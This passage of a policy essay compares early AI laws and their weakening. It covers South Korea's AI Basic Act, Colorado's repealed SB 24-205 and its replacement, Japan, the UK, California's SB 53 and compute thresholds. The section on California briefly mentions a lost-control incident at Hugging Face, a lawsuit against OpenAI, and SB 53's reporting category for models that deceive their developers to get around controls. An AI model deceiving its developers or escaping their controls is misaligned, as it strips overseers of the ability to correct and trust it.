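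Members of the Assembly proposed nine more amendments between 22 June and 3 August, as 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and supervise models that could seriously threaten national security. Another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do. A third would expand the high-impact category to include systems that assign work and manage staff. Others would relax the rules, for instance by no longer requiring a label on images in which AI only corrected the colours. Seven of the nine were in committee in early August.

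In October, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) still described the law's first year as one of guidance more than punishment. According to the headline, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, called the law a useful reference for other countries, but AWS has an interest in light enforcement. The grace period lasts until at least 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it.

### Colorado's 28 days

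Robert Rodriguez, Colorado's Senate majority leader, introduced SB 24-205 on 10 April 2024. The Senate passed it on 3 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The House took it up the same day, adopted six amendments and passed it by 41 votes to 22 on 8 May, the last day of the session. The Senate accepted the changes within hours, 28 days after the bill was introduced.

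Rodriguez had prepared the bill with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator. They wanted to pass identical bills that other states or Congress could use as a model. Shortly before Colorado's final votes, Connecticut's governor threatened to veto that state's version. Rodriguez had to drop his bill or go ahead alone, as TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) explains. Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted a task force instead, but Rodriguez proceeded with the bill.

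The end of the session explains the bill's speed better than a desire to be first, because Rodriguez would otherwise have had to start again the next year. The sponsors did enjoy being first. In Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a sponsor's press release, Rodriguez said that Colorado was "leading the way". But a politician who mainly wanted to be first would probably not have helped another state pass the same bill.

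The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill, complaining that legislators had rushed it without properly assessing its effects. Polis signed it "with reservations" on 17 May, warning of a "complex compliance regime" that might hold back innovation and asking legislators to improve the law before it took effect in February 2026. The attorney general's office, by contrast, worried that the bill contained too few safeguards. Polis was counting on legislators to fix the law later, and the policy-tracking firm MultiState pointed out that they had two sessions in which to do so.

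### What the 2024 law asked of employers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful differences in how an AI system treats or affects people because of their sex, race, age or similar characteristics. Courts usually judge reasonable care, an old legal standard, by asking what a sensible company would have done. If a company completed the steps the law listed, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

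An employer using Shortlist would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, which it would have had to repeat every year and within 90 days of a major change to Shortlist. The assessment had to describe Shortlist's purpose, data and known limitations, any risk of discrimination, and what the employer had done about that risk. It also had to include any metrics the employer used, but the law didn't specify which to use, so one employer could calculate New York's impact ratio while another picked an easier measure.

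Colorado's law applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning that its output helped make the decision and could change the result. The hospital that gives Shortlist's score and its recruiter's rating equal weight is outside New York's law, but Colorado's would have covered it because the score could change who gets an interview. The attorney general could also demand an employer's assessment without waiting for a complaint. On paper, Colorado's law was easier to enforce than New York's, but it had less technical depth.

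### From postponement to repeal

Legislators failed to amend the law in their 2025 regular session. Polis then called a special session, partly to try again, but legislators only postponed the law to 30 June 2026. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) adds that Polis supported a proposal in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was one of 40 who opposed it.

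On 9 April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued Weiser, arguing that the law violated free speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was unconstitutionally vague and denied companies equal protection. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, xAI said the law did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". The statute defines the first two at some length, but not the third.

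The US Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. According to the National Law Review, this was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under an executive order President Trump issued in December 2025. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) explains the department's argument that the law both compelled and authorised discrimination. The law covered unequal effects as well as unequal treatment, and it exempted AI that companies used only to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

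No court had ruled on these arguments when the legislature replaced the law. On 27 April, a magistrate judge granted a pause that Weiser and xAI had jointly requested. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the order, which bars Weiser from enforcing the law or opening investigations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later.

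### Haste, vagueness and outside pressure in Colorado

The lawsuit came too late to have started the repeal. Polis had asked for changes in 2024 and released draft language for a replacement in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Federal pressure may have helped pass the replacement, and the National Law Review gives it some of the credit. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions the EU's decision to delay its own law. Opposition from the governor and industry began before either and was probably the main cause of the repeal.

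The federal dispute continued after the repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws in July still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

Vagueness did less damage than xAI's complaint implies. The definitions were fairly good for a bill that passed in four weeks, probably because Rodriguez and Maroney had prepared it beforehand. "Reasonable care" left companies unsure how much testing was enough, but the opposition was mostly to the workload and the possible liability.

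Haste did a different kind of damage, because four weeks weren't enough to win over the people who would have to live with the law, starting with the governor. They bargained after the vote instead, and companies had two years to lobby against duties that had not yet helped anyone. Rodriguez put more of the blame on the law being early than on it being rushed. He told CBS News, in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), that the 2024 law was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time.

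The replacement went through even faster. Legislators were considering it by 1 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and passed it 11 days later with large majorities. But Polis had set up a working group soon after he signed the first law, so most of the bargaining was over before the bill appeared. A task force in 2024 might have led to a similar law without the repeal, though companies might not have bargained seriously if they hadn't faced a deadline.

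### The old duties and the new

The table compares the two statutes, using the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) for the new one.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | AI output helps to make a decision and could alter the result | Output is more than a minimal factor and affects the result |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty; other discrimination laws still apply |
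| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
| Discrimination the employer discovers | Tell the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Rejected applicants | Reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal | Description of the tool's role within 30 days, a chance to correct data, and human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Employers with fewer than 50 staff | Exempt from the assessment, on certain conditions | No exemption |
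| Banks | Exempt if regulators already apply equivalent rules | Covered |
| Contracts that shift liability for discrimination | No rule | Void |

The new law requires less than the 2024 law but in some ways applies more widely. It also covers software that isn't AI, such as a program that ranks applicants with a fixed points formula. Goodwin thinks its threshold may be lower too, because a factor only has to be more than minimal. But the output must also affect the result. If a recruiter would have rejected an applicant anyway, the employer could argue that Shortlist's low score made no difference. The 2024 law required only that the score could affect the result.

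The text of the 2026 law appears to widen the exemption for health care, though Goodwin describes it as narrower than before. The 2024 law exempted only certain recommendations that weren't high-risk. The 2026 law exempts most health-care providers and health insurers from nearly all its duties, except when they make decisions about employment. A Colorado hospital that uses Shortlist to hire nurses must therefore comply, but it has few duties if it uses a similar program to rank patients.

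The new law is more precise about human review than the 2024 law, which provided for it if technically feasible but did not define it. Under the new law, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, look at the underlying evidence, and not simply accept the program's output. An inspector could check most of these requirements.

A woman whom Shortlist marks down for a gap in her employment history would learn that the program played a part. Correcting her data wouldn't help, because the gap is real and employers don't have to correct scores. A human reviewer might overrule the program in her case, but neither she nor the reviewer would see that it ranks women lower in general. The annual assessment could have revealed that pattern. Goodwin expects many companies to test their tools anyway, because they can no longer use contracts to shift liability for discrimination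 to each other. Large companies seem more likely to do this than small employers that buy a program and trust it.

### Preparing for January 2027

Colorado's secondary rules are late again. Weiser's department published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) expected the final version only shortly before the duties start on 1 January. His *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least 12 months to comply and a narrower rule on when a tool materially influences a decision. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The department kept the start date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a milder version of South Korea's grace period.

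Enforcement may not begin in January. The April court order also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in that session, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still on hold. The legislature gave the department $46,190 to implement the new law in the budget year that ends in June 2027, on the assumption that it would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

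## Whether the race explains the weakness

If status competition weakens AI laws, the governments that most wanted to be first should have the weakest laws, and governments that waited should have stronger ones. The table compares the five main cases with two later laws, from Japan and California. It leaves out the UK, which has no general AI law.

| Law | First-mover claim | Months from proposal to adoption | Key terms left for later | Regulator and maximum penalty | Enforcement by December 2026 | Duties cut or delayed |
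|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, AIDA | Weak | Never adopted, after 31 months | "High-impact" (until 2023), "material harm" | Minister, with a commissioner in the same department; C$25 million or 5% of revenue | None possible | All lost |
| China, generative AI measures | Moderate | 3 | "Effective measures", until a standard followed | CAC and other bodies; suspension | Officials hold back public chatbots until they pass tests | Several softened before adoption |
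| EU, AI Act | Strong | 38 | Test methods for high-risk systems | AI Office and national authorities; €35 million or 7% of turnover, for banned practices | Requests for information, no fines | High-risk duties delayed by 12 to 16 months |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Strong | 1, from the merged bill | "High-impact" | Science ministry; 30 million won | Mostly on hold | Start date kept, most fines suspended |
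| Colorado, 2024 law | Strong within the US | 1 | Which measure of bias to use | Attorney general; $20,000 per violation | None | Delayed, then replaced |
| Japan, AI promotion act | None | 3 | Almost everything | No penalties | Advice and guidance only | Had almost none to cut |
| California, SB 53 | Moderate | 9 | How much risk is acceptable | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | Lawsuit against OpenAI, at least partly under older law | Governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 |

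The ratings of first-mover claims depend on whether the claim was true of something important and whether politicians made much of it. Canada's claim is weak because the EU had proposed its law 14 months earlier, and Canadian ministers boasted mainly about their 2017 strategy. China's rules were early but narrow, and recognition seems to have been a minor motive. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, calls SB 53 the nation's first law on developers of the most advanced models. But California's governor had vetoed such a bill a year earlier, so he was evidently not racing.

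The months in the table don't include work done before each bill appeared. This matters most for South Korea, where a committee had 19 earlier bills to draw on.

### Governments that waited

Japan's government sent its AI bill to parliament in February 2025, and parliament passed it in May, five months after South Korea's vote. The act mainly promotes AI research and use. Companies must cooperate with the government's AI policies but face no penalty if they don't. Officials can investigate when AI has violated people's rights and advise the company responsible. If they found that Shortlist ranks women lower than equally skilled men, they could urge its maker to correct the program, but this act wouldn't let them force the maker to do so. Japan's law on equal treatment at work would still apply to the employer.

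Japan's law is the least enforceable in the table, and a race to regulate first did not produce it. The government said it wanted Japan to be the world's friendliest country for AI. Japanese legislators could already read the EU's and South Korea's laws, and chose a milder one. The act has also been durable so far, but only because it imposes almost no duties that anyone could postpone.

The British government has largely kept to Sunak's promise not to rush. Its AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has specialists who test the most advanced models, often before release. But it needs companies' consent, and it can't delay a release or fine anyone.

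Existing British regulators have powers over particular uses of AI. The data protection regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. In 2024 it published the results of audits of companies that make AI hiring tools and made almost 300 recommendations. The companies took part voluntarily, but the auditors examined how the tools worked, which New York's inspectors apparently hadn't done when enforcing a law written for such tools.

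California's legislature passed its first bill on advanced models, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it singled out large models regardless of how people used them, and asked a group of academics for advice. After the group reported in June 2025, legislators expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September.

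California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The EU's law is less clear on this point, and lawyers still disagree about how far its duties cover models before release.

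SB 53's fines are small. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a court could have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, if a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million.

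California has nevertheless acted faster than the EU over OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public and calling its practices a "public nuisance", Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

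Bonta didn't need SB 53 to make those claims. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, and the break-in apparently hurt nobody. It might fit better under another reporting category, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls. Either way, California could act quickly mainly because it already had an attorney general with investigators and broad powers, which a government can have whether it passes an AI law early, late or not at all.

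### Does speed go with weakness?

Four of the six laws in the table that passed took effect on the date first set. The exceptions are Colorado's, which took four weeks to pass, and the EU's, which took more than three years.

The EU's legislators had about 40 times as long as Colorado's, but neither law's duties on hiring software had begun to apply by December 2026. The EU spent the extra years more on the text of the AI Act than on what companies and inspectors would need to use it. The European Parliament records that the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. However, the long negotiation may have made the AI Act harder to abandon. By 2024 the EU's governments had spent years agreeing on it, while Colorado's governor had doubts about his state's law when he signed it. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, but Colorado dropped its annual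 assessments.

Colorado and California are the closest comparison. In 2024, legislators in each state sent a Democratic governor an AI bill he had doubts about. Jared Polis signed Colorado's bill and asked legislators to improve it later. Newsom vetoed California's and took advice before the state passed a law. California's eventual law took effect on time, while Colorado's never took effect, which is the best evidence here that waiting helps.

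But SB 53 applies to a small number of AI developers, while Colorado's law would have covered thousands of employers that merely use a program like Shortlist. Both states also ended up with something milder than their first bill, but only Colorado's cuts count against its law's durability, because California made its cuts before passing the law. This measure of durability therefore favours governments that wait, because companies can win the same concessions without anyone having to repeal a law.

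Comparing South Korea with Japan suggests that racing does not weaken rules. Both governments wanted AI to bring growth, and South Korea's also hurried to regulate early. Yet South Korea's law includes labelling duties, fines and a power to suspend dangerous services, all of which Japan's lacks. Even with most penalties on hold, South Korea has more that it could enforce later. Racing may even have strengthened its law, since a government would struggle to claim that it leads the world in regulating AI without imposing some requirements.

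Speed seems to have done more damage to the clarity of South Korea's law. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, including 212 about the transparency rules and 117 about what counts as high-impact AI. The questions concern basic points that the ministry had already tried to explain in guidelines, though a busy help desk may also be a sign that companies are trying to comply.

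One of the gaps was probably avoidable. 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that in November a lawyer, Kang Ji-won, gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so doesn't have to tell applicants about the program. An employer that built its own version of Shortlist could say much the same. Kang didn't think this reading was right, but wanted the law to rule it out. The EU's act already covered systems that a company builds for its own use, and Korean legislators could have copied that before they voted, so the gap looks like a result of haste.

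South Korea may still fix the law. On 6 November its national AI strategy committee decided to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

### Lobbying and competition for investment

Rules can turn out weak even if no government cares about status. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. First a government decides whether to regulate, and then companies comply with the rules or evade them. If they evade them, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Finally, a company can leave the market.

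Suppose complying costs Shortlist's maker $50,000 a year, and the largest fine is $20,400, as in South Korea. Breaking the law is then cheaper, even if the company is certain to be caught. If the regulator might instead suspend the program, costing the company $1 million in sales, complying is cheaper once the chance of suspension is above 5%. For now that chance is close to zero in South Korea, because the ministry has put off most investigations.

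Governments also compete for AI companies, which can exploit this by playing one government off against another. The full article, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), describes a trade-off. If a government tolerates evasion, companies can take advantage of laxer rules elsewhere, but if every government insists on its own rules, companies may have to build a separate product for each country, which is expensive. Lancieri and colleagues also warn of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve companies more than the public. They think the French company Mistral partly achieved this in the EU. Its success does seem to have been only partial, because the French government argued for voluntary codes but the EU adopted binding duties.

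This theory predicts weak rules wherever a government wants to please the industry, whether it regulates first or last. It therefore explains Japan's weak rules, which the racing argument can't. It also fits South Korea's small fines and the EU's special treatment of machinery.

Lobbying explains vagueness less well, because companies don't usually ask for vague rules. In both Canada and South Korea, they complained about the vagueness. Lobbying better explains why governments later cut or delayed some duties. It may also combine with haste, as it probably did in Colorado.

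Companies can also challenge laws in court. xAI sued California in late 2025 over a law on training data transparency, a few months before it sued Colorado, as Simpson explains in *xAI v. Bonta*. The California law had taken the usual number of months to pass, so a slower process doesn't prevent lawsuits.

The desire for investment and the desire for status are especially hard to separate in South Korea. Officials there said early rules would reduce uncertainty for companies, so the desire for investment could explain both why the law came early and why its fines are low. The desire for status would then explain little beyond the decision to keep the start date.

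### Pressure to deregulate

Governments are also racing to develop AI, which can push them to regulate less. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up safety rules in the hope of getting ahead of a rival country. This makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow companies down considerably, and the lead is worth more to national security than the rules. Abiri disputes all three. On the first, the performance gap between leading American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country might give up its rules for an advantage that disappears within about a year.

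Politicians find the reasoning attractive, whether or not the policy is wise. US vice-president JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. OpenAI and Google made similar arguments when they asked the US government to limit state AI laws. Abiri adds that the US has pressed its allies to deregulate too.

Most of this evidence is about what people said, and it is less clear how much the race changed particular laws. Abiri's main Chinese example is the July 2023 rules on generative AI, which dropped requirements for general licensing and for chatbots to be accurate. But the accuracy requirement was impossible to meet, and in practice officials still approve public chatbots before launch. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer the Chinese government's motives from speeches and successive drafts.

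The dates also limit what this pressure can explain. Abiri traces the shift in AI policy to 2022 and draws most of the American examples from 2025. Canada's government had left "high-impact" undefined by June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and Polis expressed his doubts about Colorado's law in May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. US pressure might have encouraged the EU to postpone its high-risk duties, but the EU kept the duties that matter most to American AI developers. It is also still seeking a global agreement on AI but has not yet persuaded Trump, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

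Pressure to deregulate therefore explains how governments have treated their laws since 2025 better than it explains how they wrote them. It could also hide the effects of racing, because the EU might have postponed even a carefully prepared law under the same US pressure.

### Small markets, few experts and changing technology

A government with a small market has less power over foreign companies. If Shortlist earns $40,000 a year in one country and complying there costs $50,000, its maker will leave. In the EU it might earn $2 million, so its maker would stay and comply. This may be one reason South Korea set low fines. But Canada's market is about the same size, and its bill had some of the highest fines in the table. Japan's economy is larger than either, and its act has no fines. Market size may limit how much a government can demand, but it doesn't explain what these governments chose.

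A shortage of experts explains more of the weakness than the race does. It delayed the EU's standards, left many national authorities unready, and probably made it harder for South Korean officials to answer companies' questions. It affects powerful regulators too. A November 2026 open letter, which Uuk summarises, points out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims, such as those about test results and how much computation a company used. The UK has more of the necessary testers, but they have no power to demand access.

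However, haste can contribute to a shortage of experts, because governments need time to train inspectors and commission standards. If a government wants to be first and so sets a start date before its inspectors are ready, the shortage is one way racing does harm. The EU's two-year timetable probably had little to do with status, so the shortage there is mostly evidence against the claim that racing weakens rules. The shortage in South Korea may partly support that claim.

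Technology also changed while some legislators were working, most obviously when ChatGPT appeared. This is a good explanation for late chapters and sudden amendments, but it can't explain the gaps in South Korea's or Colorado's laws on hiring and lending. Both legislatures voted at least 17 months after ChatGPT's release, and employers had been ranking applicants with software for much longer. The EU's delays also affected the uses of AI that had changed least.

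New technology may still expose gaps that legislators couldn't have foreseen. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at South Korea's National Assembly, said at the same seminar as Kang that AI agents make it hard to tell who is responsible for an accident. An agent may take many steps in a short time, and the fault could lie with the model's developer, the company that runs it or a later update. Jeong thought the AI Basic Act dealt too little with compensation for victims, but wanted the government to study the effects of any new rule before adding it (김).

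### The limits of eight cases

Adding Japan, the UK and California brings the number of governments to compare to eight. Status and the six rival explanations make seven possible causes. If each is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, so most never occur in the data. No two governments differ only in how much they wanted to be first. Even Colorado and California regulated different companies for different reasons.

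The choice of cases also makes racing look worse. These five early laws attracted attention partly because people called them firsts, and later because something went wrong with several of them. An early law that worked without controversy would be easier to miss. The comparison cases are no more random, since few US states besides California have both a vetoed AI bill and a successful replacement.

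Legislators have also had more time to weaken or postpone the early laws. By December 2026 the AI Act had been in force for 28 months and SB 53 for only 11. Colorado postponed its first law 15 months after the governor signed it, and SB 53 reached the same point only this month. Legislators might still weaken SB 53 next year.

Finally, the governments didn't act independently. Later legislators read earlier laws, so a definition in South Korea's law, good or bad, may be based partly on the EU's. Treating the laws as separate experiments would count some of the same decisions twice.

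Better evidence would have to come from inside governments. South Korea is the most promising place to look because officials there could have postponed companies' duties in January 2026 and chose not to. If records of that decision showed that ministers kept the date to stay ahead of the EU, despite advice that the rules weren't ready, the case for status as the explanation would be much stronger. If the records were mostly about giving companies certainty, competition for investment would be the better explanation.

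## How the early frameworks shaped later ones

A badly drafted law does more harm if other governments copy it, and less if they learn from its mistakes. So the harm from racing depends partly on what later legislators take from the early laws. Influence is hard to establish, because two laws can be alike without one having shaped the other.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators of AI models and an exemption from competition law so that AI companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of this had been law in the EU since August 2025, which Amodei didn't mention. He may have taken the ideas from the EU, but banks and airlines have had outside inspectors for decades, so he could also have found the main idea, outside evaluation, elsewhere.

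### Five routes of influence

An early law can influence a later one in at least five ways. The examples for two of them, learning and retreat, are the weakest, and the learning example is not about AI.

| Route | Example | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | California's 2025 law on advanced models repeats a definition from the 2023 US executive order | The same unusual phrase and the same number |
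| Borrowed concept | South Korea's 2025 draft decree sets a threshold for computing power | The ministry named the foreign thresholds it had considered |
| Companies applying a foreign rule at home | In May 2018 Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to consumers worldwide | The company's own announcement, four days before the GDPR applied |
| Learning from another's failure | In 2000 the US Congress stopped states from favouring one type of electronic signature, as Utah had | The federal law targets that feature |
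| Copying another's retreat | Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, six months after the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's | Mainly the order of events |

Unusual wording or an arbitrary number shared by two frameworks is good evidence that the earlier one influenced the later one. Officials' own statements are more direct evidence, but a government may cite a respectable foreign law to justify what it already wanted to do.

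South Korea's grace period for fines resembles the EU's postponement but wasn't copied from it. The science ministry announced the grace period on 17 September 2025, two months before the Commission proposed the postponement in the Digital Omnibus. Korean officials may have known that European companies were asking for a pause, but the ministry's stated reason was to give Korean companies time to prepare.

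Lee describes South Korea's law as following the example of the EU's and Colorado's. The EU's influence is plausible, and the ministry's notes on its decree refer to the EU's act. The link to Colorado is much weaker, since Korean legislators were already working from 19 bills of their own.

No government has yet been shown to have repealed or delayed an AI law because another did. A government that copied the EU's retreat would mostly be copying a delay. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real".

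### The training-compute threshold

Several laws single out the most advanced AI models by their training compute, the total number of operations it took to train them. Because this threshold is a number, it is easy to trace from one law to the next. The EU's threshold is also a total, although Fortune reported it as a number of operations per second.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the size of the model and its training data, as in the Llama example. The other uses the hardware and how long it runs. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and gets 40% of their maximum output. The total is about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but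 below the 10<sup>26</sup> used in the US.

Regulators like to measure training computation because a company can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider may be able to check it without seeing the company's secrets. It also rises with cost, so small companies mostly escape the rules. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, although Erben and colleagues warn that this link has weakened.

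| Date | Government | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US (executive order) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revoked in January 2025 |
| December 2023 | EU (political agreement on the AI Act) | 10<sup>25</sup> | In force |
| September 2025 | California (SB 53) | 10<sup>26</sup> | In force |
| December 2025 | New York State (RAISE Act) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Starts in January 2027 |
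| January 2026 | South Korea (enforcement decree) | 10<sup>26</sup>, with two further tests | In force, most fines on hold |

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) did not explain why it set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the threshold was about five times what the largest publicly known model had used. That would make sense if the government wanted to hear about the next generation of models without burdening the current one.

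According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order also required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and had fast enough connections. A cluster running at that speed would take about 11 and a half days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> less than six weeks after the US order. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) mentions a compromise text with that threshold on 7 December, while the final talks were still going on. The negotiators may have got the idea of a threshold from the order, but the dates alone don't prove it.

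The EU evidently wanted to regulate models that already existed. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the threshold's aim as capturing "the most advanced models", which then cost tens of millions of euros to train. Experts told Fortune that only GPT-4 would have qualified automatically. The law professor Hacker (2023) thought even this threshold was too high, because at most a few models passed it.

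The think tank CERRE (2025) considers the threshold a significant departure from the technologically neutral approach of the rest of the AI Act. The threshold was also easier for others to copy.

California copied the definition in the American order almost word for word. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) quotes the order, which covers any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations". SB 53 uses the same words, as did the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its sponsors probably saw an advantage in a number that companies already had to watch for.

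New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold and a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and her office said the law built on California's framework.

South Korea's officials were equally open about their sources. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the ministry considered foreign rules "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard", and lists the EU's and California's thresholds in a note. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* traces the 10 to the 26th power figure to a US national security memorandum. California can't have been the original source, because the ministry presented its threshold 12 days before Newsom signed SB 53.

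Trump had revoked the executive order eight months before that presentation, so South Korea was partly following a standard that the US government had abandoned. The ministry also said in its release that it wanted the minimum necessary regulation, and it chose the one of the two foreign thresholds that would cover fewer models.

### A provisional number that stayed

The number in the US order, 10<sup>26</sup>, was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better criteria, but the department kept it in the rule it proposed in September 2024. In July 2025, six months after the order was revoked, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reported that 10<sup>26</sup> "has emerged as a standard".

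The EU's threshold was provisional too. The Commission wrote that the Act "initially" set it at 10<sup>25</sup>, and the Commission can change the number without a new statute. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

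Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, and tens of models were about to pass it. Erben and colleagues had recommended using such thresholds to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting the number automatically. So although the rule is easy to correct, someone has to decide to do it.

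A threshold can become outdated without becoming weak. As computing gets cheaper, the EU's covers more companies than intended, which is a burden but leaves no dangerous model out. A more serious problem is that developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustration in which a capability that would need 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training needs only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model does enough extra computation each time someone uses it. Such a model would fall below every threshold in the table, because none counts computation after training.

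Legislators in 2023 could hardly have known this, since OpenAI did not release the first widely used model of this kind, o1, until September 2024. California, New York and South Korea settled their thresholds a year or more after that, when they could have known, so their case is closer to copying a defect. California's law does require a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

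South Korea added two tests to the computation threshold, one for whether a model is state of the art and one for how severe its risks are. A model must meet the threshold and pass both tests, so the tests narrow the category and can't bring in a dangerous model trained with less computation.

The compute threshold spread from early frameworks to later ones without a way to enforce it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no government has set up an independent technical way to check the amount of computation companies report.

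### What spread to twenty other jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a developer of the most advanced models. It uses the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold from California's law to define such developers, so the number has become a convention for researchers too. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below that threshold.

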